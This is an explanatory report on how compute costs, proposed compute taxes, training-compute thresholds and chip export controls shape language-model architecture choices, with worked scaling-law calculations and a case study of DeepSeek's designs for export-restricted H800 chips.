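# Effects of compute cost and regulation on the architecture choices of AI developers

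## What are compute, architecture and the policies that raise the price of compute?

Compute is the computation used to train or run an artificial intelligence model. Developers buy or rent it as specialised chips, and it is one of the main expenses for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments have made some compute scarcer, chiefly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Legislators and researchers have also proposed taxing it, attaching legal duties to large amounts of it, or banning amounts above a limit. These measures have aims such as revenue, safety or national security, but they may also affect a model's architecture, which is the way its layers, attention, experts and memory fit together. Developers who pay more for compute have a reason to change the architecture, though how often they do so is mostly unmeasured. Some architectures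 may be harder for people to inspect than others.

### Counting compute

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model performs a very long series of these operations on tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, which are often a word or part of a word. Its parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it does with a token. In training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts each next token well. Inference, the use of the finished model, has two phases, as Gschwind explains in *AI*, an overview of inference in the magazine *ACM Queue*. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (decoding), because each new token depends on those before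 it.

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again, so the total comes to six. Hence:

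Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

FLOP per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are those that a model uses to process one token. Kaplan and colleagues studied models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, replaces the total number of parameters with the active number and adds a correction for the computation needed to choose which parameters to use.

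Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Each generated token then takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so training uses as much compute as generating three trillion tokens, three times the number in the training text. That ratio does not depend on the size of the model. A heavily used model can generate well over three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) observe in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report from the research organisation Epoch, that lifetime inference often takes far more compute than training.

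Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because their texts ran to only 1,024 tokens. By their fuller formula, this work adds about one per cent at that length for a standard model that represents each token by 8,000 numbers. At 96,000 tokens, it equals all the work the rules count. Long documents and long sessions with AI agents reach such lengths, which is one reason designers have put so much effort into attention.

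### The main design options

Most language models are based on the transformer, a 2017 design that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to each token, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

A dense model applies all its parameters to every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides the feed-forward layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient designs, this lets a model's capacity grow enormously without a proportional rise in computation. Developers of openly released models have largely adopted this design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven high-scoring models whose parameters anyone could download in September 2026. It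 gives a separate count of active parameters for ten of them, and these models use roughly 3 to 6 per cent of their parameters when generating text. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token.

Attention designs differ in how much of the earlier text the model stores and consults. In full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Compressed attention keeps a smaller entry for every token, for instance by having several attention units share the same keys and values. Sparse attention consults only some of the earlier tokens, such as a recent window or a set that a learned index selects, so it can fail if the selection misses a relevant passage.

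Instead of a list, recurrent layers keep a fixed-size state that summarises all the tokens so far, and they update it with each new token. Memory use therefore stops growing, but these layers cannot look up an individual earlier token. Hybrids mix the types, usually layer by layer. Kimi K3, for example, has three recurrent layers for each layer of compressed attention. Among the 58 releases that Tan and colleagues could classify, hybrids make up none of the six from 2022 and 2023, 36 per cent of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 63 per cent of the 27 from 2026. The sample is hand-picked, and models that only mix short-range with long-range attention count as hybrids. The figures therefore show that mixing has spread, but not that attention is disappearing. All eleven of the leading open models kept some means of looking up individual tokens.

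The choice between written and latent reasoning differs somewhat from the other choices because an ordinary transformer can learn written reasoning with no change to its structure. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For the example model above, a chain of 5,000 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and lengthens the KV cache. Latent reasoning carries the intermediate steps in the model's internal numerical states instead of text, so people can't read them without further tools. One way to build it is to loop, passing a token's state through the same layers several times before the model produces the next word. Looping reduces the number of stored parameters but not the amount of arithmetic, which is why *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts a looped layer's parameters again at every pass. Latent reasoning therefore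 uses fewer tokens, but whether it uses less computation depends on how many passes replace how much text.

### Precision, distillation and serving

Developers have other ways to cut costs, many of which don't change the architecture. One is quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they occupy, and Gschwind points out that the model's structure stays the same. The number of operations also stays the same, although many chips perform low-precision operations faster.

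Distillation is part of the training recipe. The developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, and the small model may have the same architecture on a reduced scale.

Serving methods are the ways a provider runs a finished model. Batching groups requests from many users so that one read of the parameters from memory can be used for all of them. Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Gschwind reports that this at least doubles speed in many cases.

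If the price of chips rises and a company responds by using 8-bit numbers and larger batches, it has adapted to the price without changing its architecture. The boundary between architecture and serving methods is sometimes unclear. The Chinese company DeepSeek built an extra module into its V3 model to predict tokens further ahead, and uses it for speculative decoding, so in this case a serving method has affected the model's design.

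### One design, several costs

FLOP counts measure only part of what a developer pays for. Chips also need memory to hold the model, bandwidth to read it from that memory, links to exchange data with other chips, and electricity. Any of these can be the bottleneck.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the simplest version of the trade-off. For a dense model on one chip, the time to produce a token is either the time to read all the parameters from memory or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Suppose the example model uses two bytes per parameter and runs on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP and reads 3.3 trillion bytes each second. Reading the model's 20 gigabytes of parameters takes about 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. The two times are equal only when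 the provider serves about 300 requests together. A provider with a single user would therefore benefit greatly from faster memory but not at all from a cheaper FLOP.

An MoE with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token needs the same FLOP as that dense model under both rules of thumb, but it fills 200 gigabytes instead of 20. It also reads more from memory once the service is busy, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses a tenth of the experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 50 requests will use more than 99 per cent of them. The MoE still needs only a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model with 100 billion parameters, but its advantage in memory is much smaller.

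A mixture-of-experts model also depends on the links between chips, because its experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel to them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, calculates that communication alone would limit the model to about 67 tokens per second for each user with network links of 50 gigabytes per second, and to around 1,200 with links of 900 gigabytes per second. These are theoretical limits, and the second is untested, but both depend very little on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

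Compressed attention can make the opposite trade, using less memory but more arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the KV cache of DeepSeek-V3 takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that comes to 7 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 and about 52 for Llama. Erdil calculates that the attention step in DeepSeek's design needs four times as much arithmetic as ordinary attention. A developer with plenty of FLOP and little memory would gladly make this trade, but one with little FLOP and plenty of memory might not.

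Electricity is part of the cost of compute. Chips use power to move data as well as to calculate, and cooling them takes additional power, so two models with equal FLOP can have different electricity costs.

### Policies, by what they act on

Taxes can raise the price of compute in several ways. A compute tax would fall on the computation performed, and a token tax on the tokens processed or sold. The taxes under discussion in the United States Senate in 2026 have other bases. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data-centre services, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax tied to the energy that data centres use, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. The choice of base affects design because developers use less of whatever the tax makes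 more expensive. A tax on FLOP would favour the MoE in the example over a dense model of the same total size, but would not tax the memory that the MoE fills.

A training-compute threshold imposes legal duties, such as reporting to an authority, once the total compute used to train a model passes a certain number of FLOP. A developer far below the threshold has no such duties, and one already far above it takes on no more by training further, so any incentive the rule creates applies close to the threshold. A compute cap forbids developers to exceed a set amount. For a developer who would otherwise have gone further, it has the same effect as a price too high to pay. Where either rule counts only training compute, developers can train with less and use more compute when running the model. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that for most language tasks a developer could cut training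 compute by roughly a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times as much compute each time the model is used.

Export controls restrict which chips a seller may ship and to whom. They can also restrict remote use of chips. In November 2026 the US government issued new rules on remote use of advanced American chips, AP reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Export controls raise no revenue and don't change the price for most buyers, but they make computation scarce for the developers they target. They can also make one property of a chip scarcer than the rest. For example, a rule that limited the links between chips but not their arithmetic would constrain MoE models in particular.

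### From policy to inspection

Such a policy leads to models that are harder to inspect only if several things happen in turn. First, the policy has to change the relative price or scarcity of some resource enough for developers to notice. Developers then have to respond with a new architecture, even though lower precision, larger batches or paying the higher price might be enough. The new design also has to remain in use. If it makes a model cheaper to run, people may run the model more, so total computation may fall by less than the saving per token, or even rise. Lastly, the design has to be harder for people to examine, which is plausible for latent reasoning, because it removes text that someone could have read, but much less obvious for a smaller KV cache.

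Studies mostly measure one of these links at a time. Developers also face cost pressure without any policy. A company that processes long documents for millions of users has reason to shrink its KV cache whether or not a government has affected chip prices, so a change of architecture that follows a new rule may have already been under way.

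## How does the price of compute enter the choice of a design?

A small model trained on a lot of text can match the quality of a larger one trained on less. The small model takes more compute to train but less to run. Which one is cheaper overall depends on how much people will use the model and on the prices of training and inference, so a tax or a shortage could change which one is cheaper.

### The cheapest model of a given quality

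Developers predict quality with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model that came out of the work. It gives a dense model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

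Loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, at rates researchers estimate from the runs.

Let p be the price of a training FLOP, q the price of an inference FLOP, and T the number of tokens the model will process over its working life. By the two rules of thumb for counting FLOP, the developer pays:

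Cost = 6pND + 2qNT

One per cent more parameters raises the whole of this cost by one per cent, since N appears in both terms, and lowers the loss by about one per cent of aA/Nᵃ. One per cent more training data raises only the first term, and lowers the loss by about one per cent of bB/Dᵇ. In the cheapest design, a dollar spent either way must buy the same reduction in loss, because otherwise the developer could move money from one to the other and save. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

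(aA/Nᵃ) / (bB/Dᵇ) = 1 + qT/(3pD)

If nobody will use the model, T is zero and the right-hand side is 1. Heavier use raises the right-hand side, and the developer makes the two sides equal again by choosing fewer parameters and more data.

Prices enter this condition only through the ratio q/p. A 50 per cent tax on all compute multiplies both prices by 1.5 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the cheapest design for a given quality and usage stays the same, and the developer pays 50 per cent more for it. A 50 per cent tax on inference alone has the same effect on the design as a 50 per cent increase in usage. It favours a smaller model trained on more data. A tax on all compute leaves the design unchanged only if it raises both prices by the same percentage. A fixed charge per FLOP would raise the lower price by a larger percentage, and so would change the ratio unless the two prices were equal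 to begin with.

### A worked case

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) probably has the best constants to use. It refits the law to 240 data points recovered from a graph in the original study, and finds that the DeepMind team's fitting program stopped too early. Its estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

The target is the quality of the earlier example, a dense model with 10 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 2.063. The calculations assume that users will put 10 trillion tokens through the model and that, before tax, a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. The results below, including all the tax cases, are this report's own calculations, not figures from the papers.

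| Case | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP (10²²) | Inference FLOP (10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ignores inference | 20.1 | 0.39 | 4.7 | 40.2 |
| No tax, or 50% on all compute | 7.2 | 2.06 | 8.8 | 14.3 |
| 50% on inference only | 6.6 | 2.59 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| 50% on training only | 7.8 | 1.65 | 7.8 | 15.7 |

Planning for use matters far more here than any of the taxes. It cuts the model's size by roughly two-thirds and total compute by nearly half. The inference tax then shrinks the model by only 8 per cent, but adds about 26 per cent to the training data and raises training compute by 16 per cent. Total compute also rises very slightly, because the untaxed design already minimised it. An inference tax would therefore save no computation in this case unless people used the model less or developers accepted lower quality.

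A model also needs at least about 2.9 billion parameters to reach the target loss, however much text it is trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson found the same kind of limit with the original constants. By changing only size and data, a developer can cut inference compute by at most a factor of about five, and doing so takes about sixteen times more training. A developer who needs to save more than that has to change something else, such as the architecture.

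The exact figures are not very reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. With the original, unrounded constants and the loss they predict for the same example model, the untaxed optimum becomes 5.2 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. The inference tax then shrinks the model by 10 per cent instead of 8, so the estimated effect of the tax changes less than the estimated design. A more serious problem is that the untaxed design in the table uses 287 training tokens per parameter, but the DeepMind team fitted its law almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100.

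### How developers account for inference

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, studied the same minimisation with equal prices. They showed that it has no closed-form solution when T is above zero, so they solved it numerically. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a training-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much data, reaches that quality with 28 per cent fewer total FLOP.

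They trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter to test whether the law holds so far outside its usual range. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratios. But when they refitted the law with the long runs included, the curves became flatter, so fits to ordinary runs overestimate the benefit of extra data. The best model in the worked case is therefore probably somewhat larger than 7.2 billion parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) also links the reliability of such predictions to the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the training runs.

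Sardana and colleagues also did the calculation in money, which changes the result considerably. A chip may use as little as one per cent of its arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in training. If the figures are 1 and 50 per cent and an hour of chip time costs the same, a useful FLOP costs fifty times as much in generation as in training, and 200 billion generated tokens affect the design as much as 10 trillion would if the prices were equal. For a model of 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of use, they found that the training-optimal design wastes only 1.3 per cent of FLOP but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest design. A busy provider with large batches would use much more than one per cent of a chip's capacity, so the gap is smaller for the largest services. q also depends on how well a design uses the chip, which a developer can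 change.

Developers do seem to consider the cost of running a model when they design it. Sardana and colleagues note that Meta's researchers gave cheaper inference as a motive for the original LLaMA models, and that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 for a developer who considers only the cost of training. This is evidence that expected running costs shape models, but only indirect evidence about policy, because no tax was involved.

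Later work has changed the problem in two main ways. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, object that nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will process. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) calls for laws that account for memory and delay instead. Bian, Yu and colleagues are right, but a developer needs only a rough forecast to avoid a large loss. In the worked case, a developer who plans for 10 trillion tokens pays about one per cent more than one with perfect foresight if the model processes 15 trillion, and a third more if it processes one trillion.

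Bian and colleagues add a result that matters more for architecture. They hold the number of parameters and training tokens fixed and vary the model's shape: the width of its layers, the split of parameters between attention and feed-forward layers, and the number of attention units that share keys and values. They trained more than 200 models with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters. Wider layers and a smaller share for attention made models faster, partly by shrinking the KV cache, but reduced quality past a certain point. Their best design with 3 billion parameters produced up to 42 per cent more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. That amounts to about 30 per cent less chip time per token, which would offset nearly all of a 50 per cent tax on inference. Developers would benefit from that saving even without a tax.

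*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho et al., 2026) drops the assumption that each question needs only one answer. A developer can instead sample many answers, and with a smaller model can sample more of them on the same budget. The paper fits a scaling law to 106 models and finds that the best model becomes much smaller still, trained on far more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. This still holds after further training on examples of good answers. The result comes from simple tasks and models below one billion parameters. The paper also counts a question as solved if any sampled answer is correct, so the result applies best to work such as programming, where a test can identify the correct answer.

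### Experts and memory

All of this concerns dense models. A mixture of experts needs a separate term for memory. If Nₐ is the number of active parameters, M the total number, and r the cost of keeping one parameter in memory for as long as the model is in service, then a rough version of the developer's bill is:

Cost = 6pNₐD + 2qNₐT + rM

Adding experts raises M but lets the developer reach the same loss with less arithmetic. The developer keeps adding them until the memory for one more expert costs as much as the arithmetic that expert saves.

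Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, measured this exchange with more than 280 models of up to 5 billion total parameters. When only training compute was limited, more experts always helped if the developer also adjusted the model's size and the amount of training data. At 10²² FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 137 billion. When memory is also limited, their scaling law gives a different result. For a training budget of 10²³ FLOP, the best choice is a dense model if everything must fit on a 24-gigabyte chip, 8 experts on an 80-gigabyte chip, and at least 32 on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

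They also found, to their surprise, that a mixture of experts can beat a dense model that takes up the same memory. With 1.1 billion parameters in total, their models with two and four experts needed 36 and 61 per cent fewer FLOP per token than the dense model and still reached a lower loss, because the saved compute was used to train them on more text. Expensive memory therefore weakens the case for mixtures of experts but doesn't always rule them out. The models tested are small by current standards and use a simple design in which each token goes to one expert.

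In this larger problem, a uniform percentage tax is neutral only if it also covers memory. A levy on chip rental would raise p, q and r in the same proportion and leave the best number of experts unchanged, but a levy on FLOP alone would favour more experts. The effect of a FLOP levy may be weaker in practice, because developers rent arithmetic and memory in the same chip, and one who needs many chips for their memory also gets a lot of arithmetic.

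### What a uniform tax can still change

Neutrality holds for a fixed quality, but a developer facing a higher bill may settle for a worse model. With a 50 per cent tax on compute, a fixed training budget buys a third less of it. Under the constants above, the developer would cut both parameters and data by just under a fifth, so the ratio between them would hardly change. The part of the loss that training can remove would rise by about 7.5 per cent. If higher prices also lead people to use the model less, T falls, and the best design shifts back towards more parameters and less data.

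The developer can also replace taxed compute with untaxed inputs. Besides memory, these might include better training data or chips in another country, but the most relevant to architecture is engineers' time. Suppose a new attention design would save 10 per cent of a $100 million compute bill. A developer would spend up to $10 million to find it, or up to $15 million if a 50 per cent tax raised the bill. The tax therefore makes some redesigns newly worthwhile, first for the companies with the largest bills. However, architecture research also needs compute. If the research budget went entirely on taxed compute for experiments, the cost of research would also rise by half, and the tax wouldn't change the decision.

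Economists call this kind of response induced innovation. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, a working paper by Popp (1999), traces the idea to J. R. Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when one factor of production becomes relatively more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's later theory of directed technical change adds that inventors also consider the size of the market for an invention, which may lead them to favor inventions that use the more plentiful factor. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily users can replace one factor with the other. In this theory, a higher price for compute doesn't necessarily lead to designs that use less of it. If a tax on compute also shrinks the industry, it reduces the reward for improving the industry's designs.

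### What happened when energy became dearer

The best evidence on induced innovation comes from energy, where prices have varied widely and patents provide a record of inventions. Popp sorted American patents from 1970 to 1994 into 22 energy technologies, such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat, and compared each technology's share of all patent applications with the price of energy. In most of them, applications jumped during the energy crises of the 1970s but peaked late in the decade, while prices kept rising until 1981. He took this as a sign that inventors were running out of easy ideas, and used citations between patents to measure how useful the existing knowledge still was. The published version, Popp (2002), reports that both the price of energy and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on innovation.

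Patents measure inventive effort rather than what people use. *The induced innovation hypothesis and energy-saving technological change* (1999) studies products, including air conditioners and gas water heaters. Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of innovation, but they did affect its direction for some products but not others. In the earlier working paper, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) report that the response to prices grew substantially after the government required labels showing energy use, and that a sizeable part of the improvement in efficiency seems to have been unrelated to prices or rules.

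*The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) estimates that two thirds of the fall in energy use after a price rise came from replacing energy with other inputs, and one third from innovation induced by the higher price. If compute behaved similarly, developers would at first respond to a tax mostly with changes they already know how to make, such as using lower precision or more experts, and less with new architectures.

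The comparison with energy is loose, though, because the buyer of an air conditioner pays for the electricity but doesn't design the machine, which is why labels helped. A large AI developer often both designs the model and pays for the compute, so it might respond more strongly to prices. Efficient designs also spread easily. A developer in an untaxed country can copy an attention method from a published paper, so a tax in one place could affect architectures everywhere, and comparing taxed with untaxed developers would then underestimate its effect. The improvement that energy prices didn't cause also has a parallel in AI. Gschwind notes that developers now consider inference costs before they build a model, citing mixtures of experts and compressed attention as examples.

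### The hardware lottery

Some dispute that relative prices are the main influence on which designs succeed. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it's better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Researchers made rapid progress only after they adopted graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

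Chip development then reinforces the success of established designs. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. Her example of a design that suffered is the capsule network, which was meant to recognise rotated objects in images more reliably. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could also hold back alternatives, such as models that generate text by diffusion, a process of gradual refinement. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also influence hardware, because those who write software for a new kind of hardware help create a market for it.

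Part of Hooker's account fits into the cost formula. A design that suits the chip poorly leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle, so each useful FLOP costs more. Pruning is a simple example. Removing individual parameters from a finished model reduces the nominal amount of arithmetic, but as Gschwind points out, standard hardware can't easily exploit the scattered gaps, while removing whole blocks gives a smaller model that runs faster. A uniform tax raises the cost of running both kinds of pruned model by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is cheaper.

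Her larger claim is about ideas that never get a fair test, and the formula leaves those out because a developer can only minimise cost over designs that someone has already made to work. Mixtures of experts are compatible with both accounts, even though they became common on chips that engineers had designed with dense models in mind. Each expert is itself a set of matrix multiplications, so the design saves arithmetic while still using operations that the chips do well. Its adoption shows that developers economise within the range that hardware allows.

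Hooker admits that her thesis is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips, but the two accounts imply different effects of policy. If relative prices are the main influence on design, a tax that falls unevenly on training, inference or memory should change designs as the formulas predict, even with the same chips. If available hardware is the main influence, such a tax would do little until chipmakers changed their products, and a rule about which chips developers can buy could change their designs even if the average price of compute stayed the same.

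## What did chip export controls do to model architecture?

American controls on advanced chips are the closest thing to a test of these ideas, because since 2022 they have made compute scarce for Chinese developers but not for most of their competitors. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, whose engineers have published their reasons for many design choices. They attribute a few of those choices to the restricted chips and most of the rest to costs that all developers face.

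### Designing for the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to Nvidia's H100, but slowed in two ways to comply with regulations. It is slower at very high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly use, and its NVLink connections to other chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. To compensate for the slower links, DeepSeek gave each eight-chip machine eight fast connections to the network that joins it to other machines.

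The slower links affected how DeepSeek divided training among its chips. Tensor parallelism, a common method, splits the matrices of a single layer among several chips, which must exchange and combine their partial results before the next step can begin. This happens in every layer, so it needs very fast links. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided the method in training because it is inefficient with limited NVLink speed, although the company still sometimes uses it in inference to reduce delays. In training, DeepSeek instead gave different layers to different chips, so that data crossed between them less often, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating during the transfers.

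This is the clearest documented response to the chip controls. It changes where the arithmetic happens but not the architecture, and the finished model computes the same thing either way.

The way V3 assigns tokens to experts is a better candidate for an effect of the export controls. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. In the arrangement that Zhao and colleagues describe, the 256 experts are spread evenly across eight machines. In practice, a chip can exchange about 40 gigabytes per second over the network between machines and about 160 over NVLink, which connects chips within a machine. If three of a token's experts are on the same machine, the token crosses the slower network once, and NVLink then carries copies to the chips that need them. The load on the slower network therefore depends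 on how many machines a token is sent to, not on how many experts it uses. DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four machines per token.

The limit halves network traffic in the worst case, where a token's eight experts would all be on different machines. If the router chose experts at random, it would send each token to about 5.3 machines on average, and the limit would save about a quarter of the traffic. The limit also changes the model itself slightly, because the router sometimes has to reject an expert with a higher score.

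Whether the export rule caused the change is less certain. Zhao and colleagues present the four-machine limit as a way to balance the H800's two kinds of link, NVLink within a machine and the network between machines, because NVLink is about four times as fast. The rule slowed NVLink but not the network. At full speed, NVLink would be about nine times as fast as the network, and visiting four machines instead of eight would save just as much network traffic. DeepSeek might therefore have wanted the same limit on the H100.

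Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't specify which policies.

### Choices that suit any chip

The reasons for V3's best-known features apply to every developer. Latent attention, for example, compresses the keys and values of all the attention heads into one short vector per token and stores only that. According to Zhao and colleagues, language models' memory needs have grown by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of fast memory has grown by less than 50 per cent. They don't list memory among the H800's reductions from the H100, so a developer with H100 chips would have had the same reason to compress.

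DeepSeek also justifies using a mixture of experts on the general ground that it saves computation. Training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The export controls probably had opposite effects on this choice, because a shortage of chips makes saving computation more valuable, but slow links between chips make mixtures of experts less attractive. If the cut in NVLink speed had been DeepSeek's main concern, it would have been a reason to use fewer experts.

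Zhao and colleagues discuss low-precision training alongside V3's architecture choices, though it is not one itself. V3 does most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, and they believe it was the first large open model trained this way. They first tried the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, where it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent relative to 16-bit training. The H100 also handles 8-bit numbers, and the weakness they complain of most, a lack of precision when the chip adds up many products, is common to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation. The format does reduce the load on links, since sending tokens to experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halves that traffic.

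### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's later models save computing resources mainly on long texts. V3.2 added sparse attention guided by a learned index. V4, which the company released as a preview in April 2026, compresses the text first and alternates between two kinds of attention layer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one kind merges every four tokens into a single entry and then selects the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in the larger version of the model. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. With a text of a million tokens, the first kind selects 1,024 entries out of 250,000, and the second uses all of its roughly 7,800. Both also use the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed.

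DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, needs 27 per cent of the FLOP per generated token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that V3.2 needs. The FLOP figure adjusts for numerical precision, so it isn't a plain count of operations. Lower precision also accounts for some of the memory saving.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | KV cache at a million tokens, relative to V3.2 |
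|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 7% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 | 8 for prefill, 16 for decoding | about 2% |

These savings depend heavily on text length. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion, so for a short question the newer model needs about a third more arithmetic. DeepSeek used part of the compute it saved on long texts to run a larger model.

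The engineers' stated reasons are long chains of thought, long documents and AI agents that work for many steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper on a model from September, similarly identifies computation, storage and data movement as the main obstacles to cheaper service. That model's cache for the full text takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, compared with 7 gigabytes for V3. The model also has a new two-part structure that lets most prompt tokens skip much of the work in the upper half of the layers, so reading uses only half as many active parameters as writing. Any company that serves agents with long prompts would benefit from this, whichever chips it uses.

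V4 also drops V3's limit on the number of machines per token. Instead of reducing the transfers, DeepSeek hides them. It divides the experts into small groups, and while the chips calculate for one group, tokens for the next are on their way and finished results are returning. The transfers then add no time as long as they take no longer than the calculation. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro needs 6hd FLOP and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the vector that represents the token and d, which is 3,072, is the inner width of the expert. The condition is therefore:

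Chip speed / link speed ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, like the one in the first section, would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second. The H800's NVLink comes close to that in practice, but V3's network between machines reached only a quarter of it. Links faster than this threshold bring little benefit, and DeepSeek's engineers advise chipmakers to aim for this balance between computing speed and link speed instead of ever faster links. An export rule that slowed the links would hardly affect a model like V4 until it pushed them below the threshold.

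DeepSeek dropped the routing limit once it found another way to deal with slow transfers. It has kept and extended compressed attention and mixtures of experts, which it adopted for more general reasons.

### What is known about V4 and Huawei

In line with Hooker's argument about hardware, controls could also affect architecture by changing which chips a company designs for. Many news reports described V4 as made for Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence for this is stronger for running the model than for training it.

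DeepSeek's engineers say they tested the method for hiding transfers on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong baseline. Their description of V4's training set-up gives batch sizes and learning rates but doesn't name the chips. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* cites Huawei as saying that some of V4's training ran on its chips. The article also notes that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips, without saying whether export bans covered them. Neither company's statement shows how much of the training ran on Huawei's chips.

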